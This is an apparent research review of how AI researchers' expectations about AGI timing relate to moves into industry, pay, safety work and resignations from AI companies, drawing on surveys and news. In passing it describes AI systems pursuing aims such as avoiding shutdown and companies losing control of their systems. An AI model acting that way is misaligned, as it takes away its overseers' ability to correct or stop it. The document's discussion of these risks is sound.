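The factor of 100 compares people who differ in both seniority and citations, so it does not isolate the effect of either. If it is a ratio of probabilities, the average veteran's chance of moving is at most 1% a year, since the young star's chance cannot exceed 100%. Akcigit and colleagues found that 3.4% of all academic AI researchers in the United States were leaving each year by the early 2020s. The veterans in the comparison must therefore leave less often than academic AI researchers overall, and the ratio reflects how rarely they leave as well as how often young stars do.

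A publication database may also miss many of the veterans who leave for industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year. A star who publishes less still appears in the database at a company, but an average researcher may stop publishing and never be counted as having moved. This would inflate the ratio, but the direction of the finding is probably right, since Census records also show that researchers under 40 left academia more often than older ones.

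Employers play a large part in choosing who moves. Miserocchi and colleagues showed this using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' reports and the papers it rejects. Among 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee ratings, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by about three percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, who also became ten points more likely to join one of the conference's corporate sponsors within three years.

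Having a paper accepted gives nobody a reason to expect AGI sooner. Acceptance made companies more interested in these authors, or made the authors more confident in applying. If a survey found many recent AI authors at leading companies, readers could easily mistake this for an effect of beliefs about AI timelines.

The timing of the brain drain is also evidence against timelines as its main cause. Top industry pay began to rise in the early 2010s, as neural networks made large gains in image recognition. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Yet the typical researcher's timeline barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys by Grace and colleagues. A minority with much shorter timelines could still have left first, and neither dataset records what the people who left believed.

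After 2017, the annual rate at which young researchers moved to large firms more than 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. This suggests that the extra researchers went to established businesses rather than start-ups founded to build AGI. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may come from Google moving into the older group. If so, younger firms must have been hiring more than the flat 2.6% suggests.

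### What researchers will accept less pay for

Economists use the term "compensating pay difference" for the extra money that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job, or the money a worker gives up for an attractive one. The classic example in research is Scott Stern's 2004 study *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* Stern looked at biologists with several job offers to see whether employers that let scientists publish offered lower pay.

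Stern compared the job offers that each scientist had received and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. Comparing offers made to different people hides this effect, because the best scientists tend to receive both higher pay and more freedom. Schneier and Sanders put the discount for being allowed to publish at roughly 20%, so a company that forbids publication would have to pay $125,000 to match a $100,000 job that allows it. The typical pay gain from leaving academia for industry is 63%, well above that 25% premium, so a researcher who valued publishing this much could still be better off leaving.

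However, researchers vary widely in how much extra pay they would want for giving up publishing. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would give it up for no extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who valued it for helping them in the job market. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more.

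A short AI timeline should affect these two groups differently. If universities will stop hiring human researchers within a decade, a long publication list loses much of its career value, and a secretive company can offer less extra pay to make up for not publishing. Someone who publishes to advance knowledge has no such reason to accept less, and may ask for more if they think open research matters most in the years before AGI. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reports that AI companies have been publishing less, so more of their recruits now have to choose between pay and publishing.

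Employers may also have to pay more if people think the work is wrong. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, model a worker who accepts a job if

w − c − θm ≥ u.

Here w is the wage, c the cost of effort, m how immoral people consider the job, θ how much this worker cares about avoiding immoral work, and u the value of the best alternative. The lowest acceptable wage is therefore u + c + θm. Jobs that people consider more immoral should pay more, and the workers who take them should be those who mind the immorality least.

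Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for differences between workers, jobs and industries, they found that an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, depending on who chose the industries and who rated them. Tobacco, weapons and lending differ from other industries in many ways, so the researchers also ran laboratory markets in which only the morality of the job changed. Participants competed for a job advising a client. In the immoral version, they had to recommend an option that would cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. This version persistently paid more, and the job went more often to people who had been willing to lie for money in an earlier game.

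If AI researchers come to see building more capable systems as wrong, the same process would raise pay for capabilities work and leave that work to the people least worried about the danger. The effect of a researcher's timeline would then depend on what they expect AGI to do. A researcher who expects it soon and fears it may demand a higher wage to help build it, while one who expects it to cure diseases may accept a lower wage. Participants in the Swiss study did not rate AI companies, and a premium of 7–15% would explain only a small part of the pay gap between universities and industry.

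A second experiment is relevant to researchers who think they could do good inside a company they distrust. Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of jobs, so refusing one did not prevent harm, but anyone who was hired could pay to reduce the harm. Participants with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid the immoral job. Those who took it paid to reduce the harm surprisingly often, and more often than people hired for a beneficial job paid to increase its benefit.

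### How a short timeline changes the value of pay

Suppose a researcher spends $60,000 a year and can save $90,000 a year in one job or $940,000 a year in another. Ignoring taxes and interest, the savings from one year of work would cover 1.5 years of spending in the first job and about 15.7 years in the second.

| Years until paid work ends | Lower-paid job | Higher-paid job |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 63 |
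| 10 | 15 | 157 |
| 30 | 45 | 470 |

After 30 years, either job has paid for a normal retirement, so the researcher can choose the one they prefer. If paid work ends after four years, the lower-paid job has covered six years of spending and the higher-paid job about 63. The shorter timeline reduces the total pay gap from $25.5 million to $3.4 million, but the smaller sum now decides whether the researcher can support themselves. A shorter payoff period therefore strengthens the case for taking the best-paid job available now, even though it weakens the case for long training.

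Interest makes the contrast sharper. Savings can last indefinitely once their annual return covers the researcher's spending. If they spend c and save s each year, and savings earn a return r after inflation, this takes

n = ln(1 + c/s) / ln(1 + r) years.

At a 5% return, becoming financially secure takes 10.5 years in the lower-paid job and 1.3 years in the higher-paid one. At a 2% return, the times are 25.8 and 3.1 years. Taxes lengthen the wait, but even if they took 45% of the million-dollar salary, the higher-paid researcher would be secure in 2.4 years at a 5% return.

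Fear of losing future earnings is therefore a good reason to take a very well-paid job but a poor reason to stay in it for long. In June 2026 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, challenged AI company employees by asking how much wealth they need before leaving. For the researcher in the example, the answer is $1.2 million at a 5% return or $3 million at 2%. Many people have families to support and live in expensive cities, so they would need more, but they could still name a figure. Someone who stays after passing their figure needs another reason, such as enjoying the work or hoping to influence the company.

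It is harder to say how much money is enough if what matters is having more than other people. Technology workers use the phrase "permanent underclass" for the fear that anyone without wealth when AGI arrives will never be able to earn it. Rudolf Laine set out much of the economic argument in a December 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He argues that people born without money can now get ahead by selling their talent. If AI supplies talent more cheaply, owners of capital can buy results without hiring people, and the inequality that exists then may become permanent.

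This conclusion requires not only a short timeline but also that wages collapse, property rights survive, and neither governments nor the owners of AI share much of the gains. Someone who gave each of these last three conditions an even chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of this scenario following AGI at one in eight. That might still be enough to make them want insurance. Shares in an AI company are an unusually good form of insurance because they would probably rise in value in the same circumstances that made wages fall, while a professor's salary would not offer this protection even if it matched the company's pay.

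Money could also matter less after AGI. Today's savings would add little to anyone's standard of living if AI made most goods very cheap and people shared the benefits widely, and nothing if AI killed everyone. People who expect either outcome have reason to save less now, and so to care less about getting the highest salary.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, told a podcast in October that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026). He apparently puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years at over 50%. That probability alone would justify saving less, but not saving nothing, because he would still need money if humanity survived. He may expect not to need savings even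 then, or may have better uses for the money now. Recent forecasts cannot have caused his decision, since he made it about ten years ago.

Short timelines can therefore push people towards high pay or away from it, and nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger. No published study seems to have tested whether fear of a permanent underclass changes which jobs people take. A new study could do so by adapting the method behind *The Price of Silence*. Participating researchers would read a randomly assigned AI forecast, then choose between hypothetical jobs with different salaries. Their choices would show how much extra pay they would need to give up a university post. The experimenters should also ask participants what they expect to happen to wages and savings after AGI, since the same forecast could make people want money more or less depending on those expectations.

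### Computing power and the shortage of academic jobs

Many researchers could not do their preferred work at a university at any salary, because training the largest models takes more computing power than universities can afford. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine learning models, universities produced 15, and collaborations produced 21, according to *The New Gravity*. By 2025, industry's share was above 90%. Nur Ahmed, who studied industry's growing dominance of AI research, said in 2023 that many of the academics he and his colleagues spoke to had abandoned lines of research because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete (reproduced in beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*).

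Short timelines may strengthen researchers' wish to study large models first-hand more reliably than they strengthen the wish for money. A researcher who thinks AGI is 30 years away can wait for hardware to become cheaper or study small models in the meantime. One who expects scaling up current methods to produce AGI in three years has to go where the large models are or give up on studying them first-hand. This holds whether they expect AGI to bring abundance, catastrophe or a permanent underclass.

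The companies with the most computing power also tend to pay the most, so records of where people move cannot separate the pull of computing power from the pull of pay. Comparing subfields could help. If computing power matters a great deal, theorists who work with pen and paper should be less likely to leave than people who train large models when companies offer both groups the same raise. Another test would be whether academics who win large grants of computing time turn down company offers more often. Some academics take a second job instead of leaving. Akcigit and colleagues found that these jobs supplied a growing share of AI academics' income after 2017, although their records miss much consulting work. Universities remain the leading source of highly cited AI research, so a shortage of computing power has not stopped academics from doing influential work.

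The ICLR study provides some evidence that even a large pay gap does not draw everyone with the same qualification to companies. After a paper was accepted, male students became more likely to join top firms but no more likely to get tenure-track posts, which can lead to permanent academic jobs. For women, the reverse was true. Women may value academic work more or expect worse treatment at technology firms, or companies may have recruited male authors harder. The results do not show which of these explains the difference.

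The motives behind an individual move can be just as hard to identify. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. The job presumably offers high pay, access to unreleased models and a chance to work on safety, and any one of these could have been enough to persuade him.

Many junior researchers go to industry because they cannot find an academic job. In a survey described in *Trainees' perspectives and recommendations for catalyzing the next generation of NeuroAI researchers*, 18% of trainees in NeuroAI, a field that combines neuroscience with AI, made industry their first choice, but 39% expected to work there in five to ten years. The most popular first choice, at 39%, was a career that combined academia and industry, but only 14% expected to have one. The same article cites an estimate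 that 87.6% of engineering PhD graduates, including computer scientists, will never hold a tenure-track post. Someone who joins an AI company after years of failed academic applications may well have a short AI timeline, but would probably have left academia anyway.

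## Whether expecting AGI soon leads researchers into safety work

Researchers who expect AGI within ten years may be excited or frightened by the prospect, or may think it has little to do with their own work. For a short timeline to lead someone into safety work in order to reduce risk, they have to believe five things:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It is near enough to matter to their career.
3. It is dangerous.
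4. Research can reduce the danger.
5. They can do that research themselves.

In an invented example, 90% of researchers think AGI is possible, half of those think it is near, and half of those think it is dangerous. Of that remaining group, 60% think research can help, and 30% of those think they could do it. That leaves 4% of all researchers holding all five beliefs. If faster progress convinced everyone who thinks AGI is possible that it is also near, the share would double to 8%. But the same progress might also persuade people that too little time remains for research to help, or for them to learn the field. If those last two shares fell from 60% and 30% to 40% and 20%, only 3.6% of researchers would hold all five beliefs, fewer than before the faster progress.

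### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

The most direct early evidence comes from *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023), which draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Vael Gates chose 92 of them from people who submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds of the researchers worked in academia, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI during the interviews, which may have changed some of the beliefs Gates recorded.

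Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to replace people in all current jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. An assistant did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and Gates did not check all of it. Some people gave more than one answer. Anyone who ever gave a very wide range went into a "wide range" group, and everyone else was grouped by their soonest date. Nineteen people expected AGI within 50 years, 24 in 50 to 200 years and nine later than that, while 20 gave a wide range, 21 said never and four gave no usable answer. A short timeline here means anything under 50 years, so the interviews cannot be used to tell whether someone who expects AGI in three years acts differently from someone who expects it in 30.

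Gates also asked people, in varying words, whether they would work on alignment research. Three already did, 13 were interested but had reservations, and 35 said no. Some of those 35 misunderstood the question and described work on the safety of current systems. The other 46 gave no usable answer, mostly because Gates did not ask them. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended to skip the question with those who thought AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments about risk.

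The counts in this table follow from the percentages in the published analysis of the interviews.

| Interviewee's view | People | Answered the question about alignment work | Interested or already doing it | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will happen | 73 | 45 | 16 | 36% |
| AGI will never happen | 21 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Alignment argument is valid | 55 | 37 | 12 | 32% |
| Alignment argument is invalid | 40 | 13 | 4 | 31% |

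Gates found that people with earlier timelines were more interested in alignment research, and that none of those who thought AGI would never happen were interested. But only five of them answered the question, so their lack of interest could be due to chance. Five people picked at random from the 50 in the first two rows would all be uninterested about 13% of the time.

The pattern across dates also depends on very few people. Five of the interested people each gave a wide range of dates. The three who already worked on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years, but their work may have shortened their timelines. Excluding both groups leaves at most eight interested people to show how interest varied with the expected date.

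The alignment argument in the table is that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Among people who answered the question about alignment work, those who accepted the argument were hardly more interested than those who rejected it. The people Gates skipped would probably have been less interested, so the true gap may be larger. If all of them had said no, 22% of those who accepted the argument would be interested, compared with 10% of those who rejected it.

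Gates concluded that the question about alignment work was a poor measure of sympathy with the arguments about risk. Many people seem to have understood it as asking whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their current research. Nearly all of the 13 interested people said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no often had other priorities, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or felt they were not close enough to the forefront of AI. For many of these researchers, finding a suitable project was at least as much of an obstacle as doubt about the danger.

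Earlier in the year that ChatGPT was released, none of the specialists in natural language processing expected AGI within 50 years, yet the six who answered were more interested in alignment work than people in any other subfield. Gates warns against trusting comparisons between subfields, and six people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers show that people can be interested in alignment work without expecting AGI soon.

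### What the interviewees did afterwards

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action at work. None of the 12 had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

This could be chance. If stated interest had nothing to do with later action, about two of the 12 should have come from the 13 interested people, assuming all 13 replied, with roughly an 11% chance of none. The result therefore does not show that interested people are less likely to act, but it also gives no reason to think they are more likely to. A survey in which many researchers say they would consider safety work may thus reveal little about how many will do any.

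A "new action" could also mean many things. Gates suggests it might include getting a colleague involved, which someone could do without wanting to change their own research. A professor might say no and then suggest an alignment project to a student. A doctoral student might be interested but have a thesis to finish.

Gates found that neither a person's AGI timeline nor their agreement with the arguments about risk helped to predict a lasting change in belief or a new action. This counts against a strong effect of timelines, but only 12 people reported an action, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

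Whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something was a better predictor. It correlated at 0.49 with a lasting effect on their beliefs, and of the people who said they had not changed their mind, none later reported a new action.

Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not interviewed, so some of the 12 might have done the same thing anyway. Interviewees were answering the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, and may have wanted to be encouraging. The follow-up also did not ask whether anyone had changed jobs.

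### How many researchers worry about extinction

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 people who had recently posted papers on AI and related subjects to an online repository. About half (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive. As Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, it also took place before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers may well answer differently now.

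O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common. The researchers present the low figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

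That reading depends partly on the categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, superintelligent or sentient systems 2.0%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. Adding existential risk brings the total to at most 10.4%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Worries about very powerful AI might therefore be about as common as worries about malicious use.

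Researchers sound more concerned when asked for a probability. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This is consistent with the 3% figure, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and damaging misinformation a 95% chance can reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry.

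Each side also criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect funding linked to effective altruism influenced how the 2023 survey framed its questions about extinction.

Katja Grace, who led that survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Highly concerned respondents therefore did not produce the result. She adds that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and they analysed answers from 4.3% of the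 people they invited.

Grace's defence makes the 5% figure a more credible description of researchers' views, but less useful for explaining their careers, because people who had barely considered the subject before the survey are unlikely to have chosen a job because of it. The 3% figure has a different problem, since someone can be more worried about misinformation and still think safety research is the best use of their skills.

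A small minority of researchers could supply many applicants for safety work, even if the typical researcher isn't worried and never considers it. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 authors when they built their mailing list. If their respondents were representative, the 3.4% would correspond to about 5,600 of those authors.

Such people may be easy to find. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate was about 50% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The event probably attracted people who were already worried, but the slightly different wording and two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have affected the estimate.

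### Agreeing that AI is risky without knowing the research

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), covers more of the beliefs that lead to safety work. Field emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111, mostly academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
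| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

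Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. If the same people responded to every statement, at least 19% thought both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have had other risks in mind, or thought that only other researchers should be concerned. Respondents could agree that researchers in general should be concerned without having to do anything themselves, so the 77% figure is weak evidence of how many would change their own work.

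Many respondents also knew little about the research they would be joining. The share who had at most heard of a concept was 33% for the alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown). According to Field's summary, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well.

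Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The pattern could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from a single fellowship, would also contribute to it, because they were both well informed and worried.

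Field gave respondents one of four readings at random to test whether a short text could change their minds. Three were warnings about technology, and one was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Reading for a few minutes is also very different from learning a subject well enough to work in it.

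### What safety researchers themselves expect

People seem willing to work on safety without expecting AGI very soon. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which AE Studio ran, apparently in early 2024. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought that their colleagues generally did.

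The question used a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who gave AGI a 30% chance within five years would probably disagree that they expected it, but might still think 30% was enough to justify working on safety. The result therefore shows that people do not need to think AGI within five years is likely before they take up safety work, though the possibility may still have influenced them.

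Misjudging colleagues' timelines could affect careers. A student who believes the whole field expects AGI within five years may leave a degree early, even though most people in the field would expect there to be time to finish it. One possible reason for the mistake is that the people with the shortest timelines talk about them the most. AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, so the sample may not represent alignment researchers who do not use the site.

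Respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem but worked on it anyway. This is consistent if they thought one more person's work would improve the chances of success enough to be worthwhile.

### Why a short timeline can lead elsewhere

Someone who thinks AGI is near but not especially dangerous has good reason to choose capabilities work. They may expect AI to cure diseases, or want to help build what they consider the most important technology of their lifetime. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%). Belief in AGI might therefore lead some people into capabilities work and others into safety, and a study that counted only those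 who entered safety would miss much of the effect. However, these results concern whether AGI will arrive, and believing that it will arrive soon may have different effects.

Some people who accept that AI could be dangerous expect ordinary development to deal with the problem. Several of the researchers Gates interviewed thought companies would solve alignment as they built better systems, or testing would catch failures before release. Someone with this view could take a capabilities job and see it as contributing to safety.

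In a survey by Berg and colleagues, alignment researchers generally rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive, although about two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. A researcher who moves from an alignment group to a capabilities team may therefore be as worried as before.

A researcher who thinks AGI is near and dangerous, but doubts that technical work can help in time, might campaign for a pause or resign from a company that is building it. Resigning can immediately deprive the company of their work and attract publicity, whereas a research programme may take years to produce anything useful, so very short timelines may favour resigning over starting new research. The same pessimism could lead someone to give up on the problem and spend their time on other things.

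### The missing study of later job moves

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded researchers' AI timelines and then checked where they went to work. Field, AE Studio, and O'Donovan and colleagues each surveyed people only once, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for dates. The Gates interviews come closest, but the follow-up ended within six months and did not cover job moves.

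Gates's team could still turn the interviews into such a study with little effort. They used personal websites and Google Scholar to find out where the interviewees worked in 2022, and could do the same now. The interviewees gave their timelines more than four years ago, so a job they took later could not have influenced those answers. But they may have changed their forecasts after ChatGPT came out and before they changed jobs, in which case their 2022 timelines would do little to explain why they moved.

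The sample would also be small, with 19 people who expected AGI within 50 years and 54 who expected it later or never. If about 15% of the whole sample had since moved into safety work, a gap of less than about 19 percentage points between the groups would usually not be statistically significant. To detect a smaller effect, researchers could ask a few thousand conference authors for their timelines now and look up their employers in two years.

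## Joining, staying in and leaving the leading AI companies

Researchers who expect dangerous AGI within a few years can still disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. One may think these companies will soon make the decisions that matter, so anyone who wants to influence those decisions needs to work there. Another may think the companies are racing towards a disaster and that nobody should help them. A short timeline makes both arguments feel more urgent, but it strengthens some parts of each and weakens others.

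80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also advance AI capabilities. *Anonymous advice* collects the 11 replies, which include views on both sides. Because 80,000 Hours chose people with a range of views and only half replied, the answers can't show how common each view is. 80,000 Hours drew on them for a 2023 review of jobs at leading AI companies, whose overall recommendation was "it's complicated". The review treated transformative AI as possible within a few decades. Many people facing the same choice now expect it within five years, and some of the advice depends on having longer.

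### What a company job offers

Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, so outside researchers often study older systems. Suppose outsiders get each model six months late. That delay is 5% of the remaining time for someone who expects AGI in ten years, and 25% for someone who expects it in two. Access to the newest models is therefore a stronger reason to join these companies for people who expect AGI soon.

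Employees may also influence decisions, such as whether to release a model or pause its training. 80,000 Hours warned that few people below the most senior levels affect many specific decisions. But good employees can become part of a company's "conscience", and can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign if they see something very harmful. One of the anonymous experts favoured taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the post was very senior, and noted that shorter timelines leave less time to reach such a post. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for an experienced manager who already has an offer, but weaken it for a graduate who would need eight years to reach the same position.

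Early in a career, the main benefit is learning. Another expert in the 80,000 Hours collection argued that a junior employee's gain in skill probably does more good than their work on capabilities does harm, even if advancing capabilities is fairly bad. That argument depends on having time to use the skill. In an invented example, a graduate can either start safety work now and do 1 unit of good a year, or spend two years in a capabilities job, doing 0.5 units of harm a year, and then do 2 units of good a year in safety work. If AGI arrives in ten years, taking the capabilities job first leads to a net 15 units of good, and starting safety work now leads to 10. If AGI arrives in five years, both plans lead to 5. If it arrives in three years, taking the capabilities job first leads to 1 and starting safety work now leads to 3.

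Someone who joins a company's safety team can learn and contribute at the same time, so a short timeline weakens that plan much less. The same expert recommended asking about safety roles before assuming that the only option is a capabilities job.

### Speeding up the race

The most direct objection to joining a leading AI company is that the work may bring AGI closer before anyone knows how to control it. 80,000 Hours guessed that advancing AI capabilities in general is probably harmful, because it would leave society less time to reduce the risks.

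One of the anonymous experts illustrated this with a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one. If the world lasts only five years after AGI arrives, researchers can solve half the problem in that time, so they need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. Each year companies cut from those ten leaves another 5% of the problem unsolved. If AGI is three years away, researchers will solve only 65% of it (3/20 + 5/10). Refusing to speed up progress is then no longer enough, and someone who believes these figures has reason to campaign for a slowdown.

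Other experts in the 80,000 Hours collection doubted that one rule could cover all capabilities work. One advised against work on likely bottlenecks to AGI, such as making large models more efficient to train, unless it clearly helped alignment or came with careful safeguards. The same expert told students not to worry, because most student projects have little effect. Another thought the incentives for capabilities work were so strong that a few extra safety-minded people would hardly change its pace. Faster progress might help in one respect, since fewer companies would be ready to compete when AGI arrived.

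The argument about incentives is more convincing for one applicant than for a whole community. If one engineer turns down a job, the company hires someone almost as good. If hundreds of the strongest applicants refuse, the company has to hire weaker candidates, and the refusals may also change how the public and other engineers see the work. An adviser with thousands of readers therefore has to consider the combined effect of those readers' decisions, even though each reader can reasonably think their own refusal makes little difference.

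### Credibility and job listings

In 2023, a critic complained to 80,000 Hours about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board. Some, such as IT support and prompt engineering, seemed to have little to do with safety, yet 80,000 Hours described the board's listings as chosen to help with the world's most pressing problems. Readers could go straight to an application without seeing its warnings about such work. The critic also argued that AI companies could use their safety staff to look responsible and avoid stricter rules.

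The organisation removed one listing but kept most of the others. It replied that safety research at these companies was not harmful overall, and that even a non-safety role could be the best step for some readers. This defends the jobs but doesn't address the complaint that many applicants never saw the warnings. The critic had suggested that each listing link to advice on limiting harm, which would have taken very little effort.

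A commenter on the 2023 review compared joining an AI company to joining an oil company. Its author replied that a careful AI project could greatly reduce the risk of human extinction, and that it was less clear whether advancing AI was harmful. But 80,000 Hours had no confident view on which projects were careful, and said only that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take existential risk more seriously than others.

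A company's reputation for safety probably matters more as AGI approaches, because governments may soon decide how far to trust it. A respected researcher who joins may then do more for the company's standing than for its safety. That researcher can also take more credibility away from the company by leaving.

### How the job can change a person's mind

Two of the anonymous experts warned about value drift, in which people come to hold views they would once have rejected. One described someone who joins a company to gain skills, makes friends there, grows to admire the technology and ends up thinking the risk is overblown, without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them at the start. The other noticed that staff at companies building advanced AI tended to think alignment would be fairly easy, and attributed this partly to conformity and motivated reasoning. Unvested shares can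 also discourage staff from changing their minds, because they would lose the shares if they left.

80,000 Hours suggested keeping friends in the wider safety community, saving enough to live on for six to 12 months, and regularly checking whether leaving is still possible. Shorter timelines leave less time for a person's views to drift, but also less time to notice the change and find other work.

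### Departures and dismissals in 2026

In late August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to do safety work at METR, an independent evaluator that does not build AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives a short timeline as part of the reason. Benton thought that AI agents smarter than any living person might exist within the next couple of years, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton also thought that outside checks would make it easier to win political support for slowing AI progress, and that even keeping progress at its current pace could be a success.

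Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. In his statement, reproduced in full in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he said neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to beat less responsible rivals. He said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wanted US companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

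Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his evidence about how AI companies behave came from OpenAI. In *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. His criticism of Anthropic did not depend on its having cut corners, because he thought taking part in the race was irresponsible in itself.

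*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher was leaving the industry altogether. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss the resignation as something he could easily afford, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. But he had already called for AI safeguards, so his response is weak evidence that the resignation changed anyone's position.

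On 2 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company said it dismissed them because they had handled sensitive information without following its procedures and had broken the trust its work required.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought the company had disclosed too little. According to 凤凰网, he accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal every technical secret, but argued that the kind of information mattered. Passing a training method to a competitor would be very different from telling an evaluator about a dangerous test result. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what information was involved. Because these were not resignations, they provide little evidence about whether short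 timelines make people want to leave.

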